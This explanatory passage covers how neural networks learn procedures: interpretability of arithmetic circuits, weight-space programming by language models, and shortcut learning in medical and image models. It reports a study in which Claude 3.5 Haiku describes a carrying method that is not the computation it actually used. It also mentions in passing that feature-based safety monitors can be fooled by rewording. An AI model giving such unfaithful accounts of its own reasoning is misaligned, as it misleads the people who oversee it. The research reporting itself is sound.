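In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues worked out almost the whole procedure used by a small transformer trained to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113, so that 100 + 20 gives 7. The network trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It first memorised these and much later learned to answer the rest, a delay known as grokking.

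The procedure is easier to follow with 7 in place of 113. Take 4 + 5, which should give 2.

1. Turn each number into an angle. Seven numbers share a circle, so each step is 51.4°. That puts 4 at 205.7° and 5 at 257.1°. The network represents an angle by its cosine and sine, (−0.90, −0.43) for 4 and (−0.22, −0.97) for 5.
2. Add the angles with two identities from school trigonometry, in which a and b now stand for the angles:
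   cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b = −0.22
   sin(a + b) = sin a cos b + cos a sin b = 0.97
   This point lies at 102.9°, which is the position of 2. The full turn drops out, so the network gets the remainder without dividing.
3. Score every possible answer c by the cosine of the angle between c and this point.

| Answer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |

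With 113 numbers on one circle, neighbours are only 3.2° apart, so a wrong answer next to the right one would score 0.998, compared with 1 for the right answer. The network separates them more clearly by using five circles at once, where going up by 1 means turning by 14, 35, 41, 42 or 52 times 3.2°. The right answer scores 1 on every circle, for a total of 5. If all the circles count equally, the wrong answer next to it totals about −2.

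The evidence for this procedure is unusually good. In one combination of the hidden units, Nanda and colleagues measured 44.6 cos a cos b − 43.6 sin a sin b, which is almost exactly a multiple of the first identity. Removing the five frequencies reduced the network to guessing, while removing the other 95% of frequencies slightly improved its performance. When they replaced the network's output scores with a weighted sum of the five cosines, the loss on new pairs fell.

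*A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports periodic features and the same identities in a model that generates its answers as images. This suggests that the earlier network, which did only modular addition, was not a special case.

### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

A language model could in principle add by looking up memorised sums or by the method that children learn at school. Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku does something else. Its calculation of 36 + 59 splits into paths that run in parallel:

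- One path estimates the size. Features for "something near 36 plus something near 60" activate a feature for "the sum is near 92".
- Another path fixes the last digit. Features for a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 activate a feature for "the sum ends in 5".

Together these give 95, the number ending in 5 closest to 92. The second path does use a memorised table, but only for single digits.

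When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens. They traced the answer "95" in that conversation too and found the same features as before. They think the model learned to describe addition from people's written descriptions of it, but learned to add by getting the next token right. Nothing in that process forces the description to match the calculation. This is a single example, but it shows that a model asked about its method can describe a correct way to add that isn't the one it used.

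The feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" was also active in text that didn't ask for a sum, a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, just before the model predicted the year. The journal began in 1960, so the year of a volume is 1959 plus its number, and 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for two numbers ending in 9, the prediction changed from 1995 to 1998. The model had therefore learned a piece of arithmetic that it uses in very different texts.

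### A bag of heuristics

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues studied single neurons in four open models, including Llama 3 8B. For 226 − 68, one neuron responds because the result lies between 150 and 180, and it slightly raises the score of every number in that range. Other neurons respond to other patterns, such as an even first number. Each of these *heuristics* raises the scores of many wrong answers as well as the right one, but enough of them raise the score of 158 to make it the highest.

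About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough to keep most of the model's arithmetic performance. The researchers sorted 91% of the most important neurons into types of heuristic, then switched off one type at a time. Accuracy on the sums to which that type should apply fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points, and it fell less on other sums. The remaining heuristics often made up for the missing type.

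They also checked why the model sometimes fails. When it got a sum wrong, the matching neurons gave the right answer slightly less total support than when it got a sum right, even though more heuristics matched on average.

Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, asked whether a model uses the same neurons when a sum is written in symbols, as a word problem or as Python code. In three Llama models, they found a group of neurons that mattered in all three formats. Switching them off quickly made the models worse at arithmetic in each format, while switching off equally many random neurons had little effect.

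They then took arithmetic problems that Llama 3 8B got right in one format and wrong in another, and copied the values of the shared neurons from the successful run into the failed one. For addition and subtraction, this corrected more than 97% of the errors. They conclude that the errors come from the wrong activity in a shared mechanism, not from each format having its own mechanism. The test doesn't settle this, because the copied values come from a run that had already solved the same problem and may simply carry the answer across. Averaged over the four operations, only 30.6% of the shared neurons fell into exactly the same heuristic types in all three formats, though most had types that overlapped.

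### A helix of numbers

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found that language models represent whole numbers by combining a straight line with circles of periods 2, 5, 10 and 100. On the circle with period 10, 36 and 46 are at the same point because they have the same last digit. Together, the line and this circle make a helix, like a spiral staircase on which height gives the number's size and direction gives its last digit.

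Researchers tested whether a helix captures how GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, represents numbers when it adds. They ran one sum and replaced the model's internal numbers for the first term with those from another sum, a method called patching. This raised the score of the other sum's answer by 8.34. When they instead patched in a helix approximation described by nine values, the score rose by 7.21, compared with 3.09 for a polynomial curve that also used nine. The helix therefore preserves most of the information GPT-J uses for addition.

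"Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition" proposes that attention steps bring the helices of the two numbers together at the last token, layers 14 to 18 build the helix of the sum, and later layers turn it into an answer. It calls this procedure the Clock algorithm, the name also used for a similar procedure in a network trained on modular addition. But the researchers could not isolate the step that combines the two helices, so the use of trigonometric identities remains a guess. They also warn that the Clock could be one method among several. Even some one-layer networks trained on modular addition use a different procedure, known as Pizza.

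### Six months after August

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found in *Arithmetic in the Wild* that Llama 3.1 8B uses ordinary addition to find the month six months after August. It treats August as 8, calculates 6 + 8 = 14, and then converts 14 to February. It doesn't rotate around the circle of months that earlier sections traced to word counts, although the circle seems well suited to this kind of arithmetic and half a turn from August would also lead to February.

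They showed this by patching in both directions. When they copied the relevant internal numbers from the question about August into an ordinary addition, the model tended to answer 14. Copying numbers from "6 + 8 =" into a question about other months made it answer "February". The circles at this stage had periods such as 2, 5 and 10, as in ordinary addition, rather than 12. A circle of months appeared at the answer position only several layers later. So, at least in this task and this model, finding a neat shape doesn't show that the model calculates with it.

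The researchers also looked at month questions that the model answered incorrectly, such as which month is 20 months after October. In 63% of the patching tests on these questions, the model had calculated the correct sum (30 in this example), so the error came later, when it converted the sum to a month.

### Do these accounts conflict?

The heuristic and helix accounts largely describe the same mechanism at different levels. For example, a neuron that responds whenever the sum is even is a heuristic, but its output also moves the model's state around the circle with period 2. Both studies included GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, so the accounts can't simply describe different models.

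Feucht and colleagues found neurons that fit both descriptions. In one layer of Llama 3.1 8B, 28 of about 14,000 neurons did most of the adding for plain numbers, months, weekdays and hours. Each responded at regular intervals as the sum increased, and wrote to a circle with the same period. On each circle, the neurons' outputs combined to point to the correct position, though no single neuron represented the whole sum. Switching off the 28 neurons lowered accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%, while switching off all the others in that layer lowered it only to 86%.

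Claude's two paths are also consistent with this, since one estimates size and the other finds the last digit. But nobody has shown that Claude uses the same circles.

Researchers still disagree about whether the whole procedure counts as an algorithm. Kantamneni and Tegmark think it does, while Nikankin and colleagues think it doesn't and regard periodic features as only part of a more complicated mechanism. GPT-J gets about one in five sums of numbers below 100 wrong, which favours Nikankin and colleagues' view because a correctly executed algorithm would not make these errors. But the error rate alone can't settle the question, because a noisy version of a sound procedure would also make errors.

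In *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, Queloz and Beckmann (2026) describe language models as collections of parallel mechanisms that vary in reliability and can support, replace or outweigh one another. They argue that it is a mistake to look for one mechanism behind each ability. On this view, a correct answer is weak evidence of a sound procedure, and a model can have a sound procedure but still answer wrongly. The second point fits the questions about months, where a correct sum often preceded a wrong answer.

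### Explanations of a stand-in

The account of how Claude adds has a weakness that the studies of GPT-J and Llama mostly avoid. Lindsey and colleagues traced the paths in a *replacement network*, a more readable stand-in with 30 million features that only approximates Claude's ordinary layers. For each prompt, the researchers add correction terms that they can't interpret to make up the difference, and they copy Claude's attention patterns without explaining them. The interventions are especially important because the researchers carry them out on Claude itself.

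The researchers estimate that the method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their published examples from those successes. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that the method captures only a fraction of the model's computation even for short prompts, and that a person needed several hours to understand how the model processed a prompt of a few dozen words.

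A stand-in can also give a different reading when only the wording changes. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested stand-ins for five small open models. In their opening example, the strongest features indicate the kind of culture grown in a laboratory dish, but after a slight rewording they indicate workplace culture. A safety monitor that relied on them would then let a dangerous request through.

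One study compared the 20 most active features for each sentence before and after rewording. When one word was swapped for a synonym, the average overlap corresponds to roughly 11 shared features for one GPT-2 stand-in and 17 for one built for Gemma 2 2B. When another model rephrased the whole sentence, the overlap corresponds to roughly 5 and 14. These tests were adversarial, so they show how much features can change, not how much they usually do.

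Ladner and Althoff also point out that the model may have changed its behaviour, in which case a faithful stand-in should change too. GPT-2 did predict a different next token after 21% of the one-word changes. When they retrained a GPT-2 stand-in to match the model more closely under rewording, they could guarantee a much smaller mismatch, but still only two or three of the top 20 features were certain to survive. They attribute this at least partly to GPT-2. Someone who reads only the features therefore can't tell whether the instability comes from the stand-in or from GPT-2.

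### How much of a model's behaviour can researchers explain?

In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe an "interpretability gap" between what models can do and what people know about how they do it. They warn that the gap may widen as models grow, and say it is unclear whether current methods can catch the most serious failures, such as deception.

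The percentages in individual studies don't measure this gap. Nikankin and colleagues identified a set of components that accounts for 96% of Llama 3 8B's performance on arithmetic. But they tested it on short sums that the model already got right, and the set includes most of the model's ordinary layers, so the figure is better evidence of where the arithmetic happens than of how it works. The quarter of prompts that gave insight into Claude is a different kind of figure, because even in those cases the researchers explained only part of the computation. Neither number can be converted into a share of everything a model does.

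### Taking the weights apart

One response to the problem of stand-ins is to divide up the model's own weights. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues argue in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) that a stand-in calculates differently from the original, which makes it hard to know which weights to change to get a desired effect, or how the model will behave on unfamiliar data.

The method writes each table of weights as a sum of simple pieces. Each piece responds to one pattern in the incoming numbers and adds one pattern to the outgoing numbers. An optimisation procedure looks for pieces that add up to the original weights, with as few as possible needed for any particular input. To check that the other pieces are unneeded for that input, it searches for the combination of them whose removal would change the output most, and adjusts the pieces until removing even that combination hardly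 changes the output.

They applied this to a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. Many of the pieces had recognisable roles, including some in the attention steps, which the stand-in for Claude leaves unexplained. They used their understanding of the pieces to edit by hand the part of the model that predicts words for emotions, and the predictions changed as intended. But the model is about 120 times smaller than Llama 3.1 8B, so it is not yet known whether the method works on models as large as the ones people use.

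## In what sense did nobody write the rule?

People make most of the decisions around a trained model. For a neural network, they choose

- the architecture, meaning the layers, the units and how they connect
- the training data, and the labels if there are any
- the loss or the reward
- the learning algorithm and its settings, such as the learning rate
- the point at which training stops.

Engineers don't choose the parameter values or the procedure those values carry out. *Weight-space programming for tractor guidance controller* (2026) describes the same division of work, in which an engineer picks the architecture, the data or reward, and the loss, and an optimiser sets every weight. So the claim that nobody wrote the rule means that nobody picked the numbers or worked out the procedure. How far each part is true depends on the model.

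### A line, a tree and a network

For the three points (1, 2), (2, 3) and (3, 5), the best line was y = 0.33 + 1.5x. Nobody picked the 1.5, but a person did choose to multiply x by a slope and add a constant. With these x values, the slope is half the difference between the last label and the first. Raising the last label from 5 to 6 raises the slope to 2, and changing the middle label doesn't affect it. Someone who wanted a slope of 2 could get it by editing one label, so choosing the data here is almost the same as writing the rule.

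In a decision tree, the learning algorithm also chooses the questions. If the middle label is 3.4, the first question is whether x is below 2.5. Raising that label to 3.6 moves the threshold to 1.5, and the prediction at x = 2 jumps from 2.7 to 4.3. This change is harder to foresee, but a person can still work it out on paper, and anyone can read the finished tree.

Both parts of the claim hold for a large network. Even in the small network that learned to add on circles, the researchers chose the architecture, the pairs of numbers and the loss, but none of them chose the trigonometry it used, which they had to discover afterwards. When a network has billions of parameters, nobody can work out on paper how one more training sentence will change the weights, or read the network's procedure off them.

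### "Software 2.0"

The best-known statement of the claim is the 2017 essay *Software 2.0* by Andrej Karpathy, then in charge of AI at Tesla. In ordinary software, which the essay calls Software 1.0, a programmer writes each instruction. In Software 2.0, people specify a goal, such as matching a set of labelled examples or winning at Go, and a rough skeleton of the program, called the architecture. Gradient descent then searches for a program that fits the architecture and achieves the goal. Karpathy says he tried writing a neural network's weights directly and found it "kind of hard".

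The same essay supports the objection that people do write the rule, in the form of examples. It compares the data set to source code and training to compiling, and it calls the people who label data programmers. When a network fails on a rare kind of case, they add labelled examples of it.

The comparison fails for inputs that aren't in the data. Source code determines what a program does with every input, including those the programmer never thought about, whereas a data set contains answers only for its own examples, and training determines the rest. The six speech recognition models described earlier had the same training data but did not do equally well on recordings from another collection. The CoinRun policies ran past the coin even though the people who built the levels controlled every one of them.

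In *Compiling Known Rules into Compact Neural Agents*, Lehmann (2026) measured how little control the data can give over the rule a network learns. The experiment used 20 unpublished puzzle games whose colours, shapes and orientations could change while their rules stayed the same. A network trained to imitate a perfect player solved 92% of its training levels with familiar graphics, but only 13% of the same levels with unfamiliar graphics. Adding recoloured and mirrored levels to the training data made the network much less sensitive to graphics, but after the available training time it solved only 20% of its training levels.

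So people who choose the data can discourage a mistake they have thought of, but they can't state the correction and rely on the network to follow it. This control gives them a good deal of responsibility for the result, though it is still far from writing the rule.

### A network written without training

Karpathy's remark about coding in weights is now out of date, at least for small networks. On 2 November 2026, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues reported in *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could write a working network from scratch. One test was a miniature version of Breakout, a game in which the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball at bricks. Astra wrote the weights in a single reply, without training or running the network. The researchers call this *weight-space programming*. Earlier tools could compile programs into network weights, but only if the programs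 were written in a special language.

Maier (2026) reports in *Weight-Space Programming* that the written network for Breakout scored 517 points, against 25 for a network that Takehi and colleagues had trained by reinforcement learning for 500 million steps. In Asterix, the written network came close to the trained one (53.2 against 55.2), and in Seaquest it did worse (53.1 against 88.9). There was only one written network per game.

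Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute repeated the experiment within days and got Breakout scores of 514, 550 and 307 from three new networks (Goworek, Hickey and colleagues, *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, 2026). They also asked for networks that play Breakout mirrored or upside down, versions that exist nowhere else. Those networks averaged 515. The network for ordinary Breakout scored almost nothing on these versions, so Astra was probably not recalling a network it had seen. But the researchers doubt that the comparison with training was fair. Another group's well-tuned reinforcement learning reached about 679 points on Breakout, though possibly under different conditions.

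The written and trained networks look very different inside:

| | Written by Astra | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Weights that are not zero | 4% (815 of 20,486) | nearly all |
| Typical size of those weights | 10 | 0.08 |
| Largest weight | 1,000 | below 9 |

With such large weights, the units act as on-off switches. Two of them detect the ball's direction, four compute where it will come down, and the next layer steers the paddle to that spot regardless of the bricks.

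Goworek and colleagues then had two language models, Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, translate the network back into Python. The models could analyse the weights but not run the network. Both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested, and over 1,000 games they had exactly the same average score.

A neural network can therefore carry out a rule that something wrote. A rule is unwritten because training produced it, not because it takes the form of a network. Astra, rather than a person, wrote the Breakout rule, using abilities that came from its own training.

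Lehmann found the same kind of structure in the puzzle games. When the strongest language models designed their own networks, 93% of the parameters were exactly zero, and most of the others were small integers or powers of two. Lehmann calls these networks "programs in network form". They solved 68–90% of new levels, while ordinary Python programs written by the same models solved 97–100%.

In another test, the models had to write weights for the same architecture that had failed with unfamiliar graphics after training. When the graphics changed, success rates with the written weights fell by only 1 to 8 points. But the models had read the games' source code, while the trained network had seen only some levels, so this doesn't show that writing weights is better than learning them.

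Written weights are also fragile. In 18 of these networks, random changes about a ten-millionth the size of a typical weight cut the success rate from 51% to 31%. Further reinforcement learning, which might have improved them, cut it from 50% to 1%. Trained networks usually tolerate small changes to their weights, and Wilson thinks this is connected to why they generalise.

### Why handwritten digits are harder to write

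The Breakout strategy can be stated in one sentence: work out where the ball will land and go there. Goworek and colleagues wanted a task with no one-sentence strategy, so they asked Astra to write a network that recognises handwritten digits. Astra again had to answer in a single reply without tools, and it saw no images.

| Method | Correct on 10,000 test images |
|---|---|
| Weights written by Astra, average of three networks | 49.6% |
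| Comparing each image with the average image of each digit | 82.0% |
| The same network design, trained on 60,000 images | 96.7% |

Astra wrote detectors for strokes, bars and loops, then matched them against several imagined versions of each digit. This worked fairly well for 0 and 1, but the networks recognised only 17–23% of the nines.

The middle method is simple, but it uses 7,840 numbers taken from the data, namely the average darkness of each of 784 pixels for each of ten digits. Nobody could supply those numbers from memory. People recognise a nine at once, but they can't list all the shapes it can take or say how far the loop may open before it looks like a four. They can, though, easily label a few thousand examples, which contain this information. Karpathy explains the spread of Software 2.0 in the same way. For many problems, he says, collecting data is much easier than writing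 the program.

A later experiment supports this explanation. Toumbourou (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming builds neural networks like a 1990s researcher*, gave Claude Fable 5.2 fifty attempts at a digit classifier, with feedback after each attempt on its performance on 10,000 training images. In the best of three runs, accuracy rose from 71% to 91%. The model used 22 of the attempts in that run to measure the images, and built the classifier from its measurements. The classifier scored the evidence by log-odds, much as Graham's spam filter did. Many of the numbers in the final rule came from data, even though nobody ran gradient descent.

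Even when a task has textbook rules, a classifier for it can be hard to write. In *Weight-Space Programming for Medical Imaging*, Lindholz, Ruppel and colleagues (2026) asked Opus 5.5 and Astra to write small classifiers for X-rays, ultrasound and CT scans. They measured AUC, which for a yes-or-no question is the probability that the classifier ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5. On six tasks, the networks written by Opus 5.5 averaged 0.72 and those written by Astra averaged 0.71, while the same network trained on only 256 labelled images averaged 0.83.

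In a seventh task, the networks had to tell from an MRI scan whether a uterus bends forwards or backwards. Astra followed the textbook definition and compared the upper part of the image with the lower part, where it expected to find the cervical canal. The images didn't have that layout, and its networks scored 0.14, which means they usually gave the wrong answer. Networks trained on 117 images scored 0.996.

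Writing down knowledge can work better than learning it from data when people can state it and there is little data. In Ok and Lee (2026), *Weight-Space Programming Doesn't Need Transformers*, language models answered school science questions by writing facts such as "hollow bones make birds light" into a table. The best table got 54.4% of four-option questions right, while small networks trained from scratch on 3,358 questions got at most 32.7%. Removing one written fact changed only about one answer in 3,530, so a person can find and correct a mistake without changing many other answers. But a small language model that was pretrained on far more text and then fine-tuned on the same questions got 82.1%.

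### Working on weights that came from training

If a written network is really a program, it should be easier for language models to work on than a trained one. Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani (2026), in *Generalization, Explainability and Limitation of Weight-Space Programming*, tested this at Stanford with 210 tasks, such as repairing, merging or analysing small networks. Astra could write its own analysis programs and run a network up to 50 times, but it couldn't train anything.

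Astra passed 1,218 of 1,461 tests, including all 448 in which the weights and the task description were enough to calculate the answer exactly. One test asked how many steps a network with six counters would take before its outputs repeated, a number that could be more than ten trillion. Astra read the length of each counter's cycle from the weights and calculated the answer without running the network.

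Of the 243 failures, 241 involved weights learned from data. In most of these, the answer also depended on how the network handled real data that Astra couldn't see. One task was to change a classifier of 20 dog and cat breeds so that it recognised ten pairs of similar breeds instead. Astra averaged the weights for the two breeds in each pair, or came close to it, and failed all ten tests. Averaging can make the classifier choose the wrong pair. For example, if a photo of breed A scores 10 for A and 2 for its partner, B, while breeds C and D score 7 each, averaging gives 6 for the pair A and B and 7 for C and D. Taking the larger of the two weights at each position would have passed eight of the ten tests.

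Astra still passed 69% of the tests that combined learned weights with unseen real data. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, passed 29 of 30 tests from the tasks where Astra had done worst, compared with 13 for Astra. Part of that gain is probably regression to the mean, because the researchers selected the tests for Astra's poor results. Even so, the gain makes it unlikely that Astra's failures mark a fixed limit.

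Other researchers think the original claims were overstated, especially the claim that Astra can tell what a trained network does by reading its weights. Goedecke (2026) argues in *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights* that a good human researcher could do the same. Three lines of Python turn the first layer of the Breakout network into a picture, with the paddle's row visible at the bottom. Goworek and colleagues trained networks on three new games and found that Astra could usually describe the board's layout but mostly missed what the actions did.

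In *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, Ahmed (2026) suspects that models fill the gaps from memory. Opus 5.5 correctly said that one network was trained on CIFAR-10, a standard image collection, but it gave the same answer for networks trained on pictures of fast food. When Ahmed changed the order of the network's outputs, Opus still found which outputs belonged together but named the classes in the familiar order, which was now wrong. Ahmed didn't test Astra and doesn't claim to refute the original report.

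*The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post* (Honnibal, 2026) objects that the report mixes different methods. In the report's most famous experiment, the repair of a small language model, Astra used Python and did not simply read the weights. *WeightBench* (Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi, 2026) found that the best models tested were good at writing small networks but poor at repairing language models. Three Claude models did no better than guessing at distinguishing impossible repairs from difficult ones.

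### The line in EU law

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 makes a similar distinction between written and learned rules. It defines an AI system partly by its ability to infer from its inputs how to generate outputs. Recital 12, which explains the definition, excludes systems based on "rules defined solely by natural persons to automatically execute operations". The European Commission's guidelines of February 2025 give a spam filter trained on labelled emails as an example of an AI system. Graham's statistical filter would therefore probably count as an AI system, unlike his hand-written rules.

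However, the legal definition doesn't exactly follow the distinction between written and learned rules. The recital also covers systems that draw conclusions from knowledge people have encoded, so an expert system can qualify as AI even if it learned nothing from data. The guidelines also exclude some very simple statistical methods, such as predicting a future value from the historical average, although the data determine the result. The guidelines are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice has final authority over interpretation. The amendments to the Act that the Commission proposed in November 2025 did not change the definition of an AI system.

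Astra's Breakout network would be a difficult case. No natural person defined its rule, so the exclusion in recital 12 doesn't clearly apply. But the network is a short, fixed program that could be written as a page of Python, and if a programmer had written that page, the exclusion probably would apply.

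## When does a model rely on the wrong correlation?

A predictor can work well in both the training and test data but fail when people use the model for a decision, or in a place, where its correlation with the target no longer holds. Researchers call such a predictor a *shortcut*, or a spurious correlation, although the correlation is usually real. Four well-known cases show how such correlations get into the data through patients' treatment, the choice of target, data collection and photo backgrounds.

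### Asthma and intensive care

In the mid-1990s, a research project compared ways of predicting which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others as outpatients. One learning algorithm produced readable rules, including one that patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying.

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) explains that this pattern was really in the data. Hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. According to the talk abstract *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, doctors thought that people with asthma probably also noticed breathing trouble sooner and got help faster.

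Suppose 20% of asthma patients would die without intensive care and 5% would die with it, while 11% of other patients die. If nearly all asthma patients get intensive care, their recorded death rate will be about 5%, compared with 11% for everyone else. A model trained on log loss will learn these frequencies, and its predictions will hold up on test patients from the same hospitals. But if a hospital sends asthma patients home because the model rates them as lower risk, their death rate will rise to 20%. The records mix the effect of asthma with the effect of the treatment it led to, a problem called *confounding*.

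Neural networks were the most accurate models in the project, with an AUC of 0.86 on one data set, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum into a probability. The researchers chose logistic regression anyway. They could have corrected the networks for asthma, but they couldn't see what else needed correcting. For example, if pregnant women also received more aggressive treatment, a network might have learned that pregnancy lowers the risk. With logistic regression, they could find and change the asthma weight.

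Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues used data on 14,199 of these patients to train a model that adds up a separate curve for each predictor and a few terms for pairs of predictors. It was slightly more accurate than a random forest, and people could read it. Asthma again lowered the predicted risk, as did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, perhaps for the same reason. An expert can delete or redraw any of these curves.

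### Health costs in place of health needs

In the pneumonia project, the model predicted death, which was the outcome the doctors cared about. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines a commercial algorithm that health systems used to find patients with complex needs and offer them extra help. The algorithm predicted how much a patient's care would cost, as a *proxy*, or stand-in, for the real concern, how ill the patient was.

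Unequal access to care means that less money is spent on Black patients than on White patients, so Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same risk score. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing this disparity would raise the proportion of extra-help recipients who are Black from 17.7% to 46.5%.

Suppose two groups of patients are equally ill, but average spending is 10,000 euros a year in one and 7,000 in the other. A model trained on squared error learns these averages if its predictors help tell the groups apart. If patients qualify for help at predicted costs of 8,000 euros, only the first group gets it. A more accurate model of costs would reproduce the gap more closely, so solving the problem requires a different target rather than more data or a better algorithm.

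### X-rays that reveal the hospital

*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from three institutions to test how well neural networks work outside the hospitals that supplied their training data. It became a standard example of a shortcut, which *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) describes as a pneumonia model relying on marks in the images that differed between hospitals instead of on signs of disease in the lungs. Pneumonia was more common at some hospitals than at others, so recognising the hospital helped to predict it.

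Recognising which hospital an X-ray came from can raise a model's score a good deal. Suppose two hospitals supply 1,000 X-rays each, and 300 from the first show pneumonia but only 10 from the second do. A model that recognises only the hospital, and scores every image from the first above every image from the second, has an AUC of 0.78 on the combined images. Within either hospital its AUC is 0.5, the same as guessing. A random split into training and test images doesn't reveal the problem, because both parts contain images from both hospitals.

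The same thing happened with models meant to detect COVID-19. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, models lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from other hospital systems. Models trained on a second data set also did badly elsewhere, although the researchers had expected it to contain fewer shortcuts because it came from a single region. *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks on COVID-19 X-Rays* (Ben Ahmed, Goldgof and colleagues, 2021) reports a similar drop and suggests that networks can pick up differences in X-ray machines or patient positioning.

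### Waterbirds on water

Researchers often study shortcuts with Waterbirds, a set of bird pictures in which most waterbirds appear against water and most land birds against land. It is one of seven data sets in *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues, 2026).

Suppose the background matches the bird in 95% of the training images, and that the bird's shape alone is enough to classify 90% of them correctly. Two simple rules would then have these accuracies:

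| Images | Rule that uses only the background | Rule that uses only the bird |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | 95% | 90% |
| Link broken (matches in 50%) | 50% | 90% |
| Link reversed (matches in 5%) | 5% | 90% |

A model could also use both predictors. If their errors are independent, the best way to combine them is to add their log-odds, much as Graham's spam filter did. The background counts for ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.94 and the bird for ln(0.90/0.10) = 2.20, so the combined model follows the background whenever the two disagree, and its choices are the same as the background rule's. No other use of these two predictors gets more training images right, so the learning algorithm hasn't malfunctioned.

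The background rule has an average accuracy of 95% because it gets every bird in its usual setting right, but it gets every other bird wrong. Researchers therefore divide the images into four groups, one for each combination of bird type and background, and report either the accuracy in the worst group or the average accuracy of the four groups, weighted equally.

### Why the easy predictor wins

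Networks often rely on the background even when the bird's shape alone would identify every bird correctly, which fits their general tendency to learn simple rules. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) proves that this happens in a simplified version of the problem.

Each input in their model is a long list of d numbers, each either 1 or −1. The label is the exclusive-or of the first two numbers, so it is 1 if they differ and −1 if they are equal. The third number is the shortcut, which equals the label in all but a small share λ (lambda) of examples. The other numbers are noise. A network with one hidden layer learns from fresh batches of examples by gradient descent on log loss. Training goes through three stages.

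1. **The shortcut gets a head start.** Neither input of exclusive-or is correlated with the label by itself, so at first the gradient hardly favours the combination of the two. The third number is correlated with the label by itself, so its weights get a consistent push from the beginning. The initial push towards exclusive-or is smaller by a factor of roughly √d, or 100 for 10,000 inputs.
2. **The shortcut grows exponentially.** A hidden unit affects the output through two weights in a row, one into the unit and one out of it. In backpropagation, the derivative for each depends on the size of the other, so the two grow together, and faster the bigger they are. The true feature can grow in the same way, but it starts far behind.
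3. **The shortcut suppresses the true feature.** With log loss, the push from an example is proportional to the probability that the model gives to the wrong label. This is 0.5 at the start. Once the shortcut has reduced it to 0.02 for the ordinary examples, each of them pushes 25 times less, although it could still have helped the network learn exclusive-or. The exceptions still push hard, but there are too few of them.

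About this many training steps would be enough to learn exclusive-or if the shortcut were absent, but with the shortcut, the network's accuracy approaches 100% on ordinary examples and 0% on the exceptions as d grows. The proof requires a wide hidden layer, small starting weights and large batches. Its most restrictive assumption is that the share of exceptions shrinks towards zero faster than 1/ln d as d grows. The theorem covers only one very simple shortcut and doesn't describe what would happen if training continued indefinitely.

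When the correlation is weaker, the true feature has a better chance. Say λ stays at 5%. The ordinary examples strengthen the shortcut and the exceptions weaken it, until the model gives the shortcut's answer a probability of 95%. The two pushes are then equal, at 0.95 × 0.05 and 0.05 × 0.95. In log-odds, this is the same 2.94 that the background was worth in the bird example. But both groups of examples still push towards exclusive-or, so the true feature keeps growing. In a simplified version with one hidden unit, LaBonte and Muthukumar show that it grows at the rate

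2λ(1 − λ) × ln((1 − λ)/λ)

This is 0.28 for λ = 5% and 0.014 for λ = 0.1%, so the true feature grows about 20 times more slowly when exceptions are very rare.

The paper gives no full proof for this case, but its simulations with 100 inputs support the claim. In one run with 10% exceptions, the shortcut still dominated. With more exceptions, the network eventually learned exclusive-or and classified both groups correctly. Even then it kept the shortcut, because some hidden units had specialised in the true feature and others in the shortcut.

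### Finding the shortcuts a model uses

A correlation in the data doesn't prove that a model relies on it. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) tested whether BERT and RoBERTa, two older language models, rely on such correlations. They trained the models to decide whether a second sentence follows from a first, contradicts it or does neither. In the training data, the odds of a contradiction are 2.86 times as high when the word "never" appears. If a third of the pairs without "never" are contradictions, about 59% of the pairs with it are.

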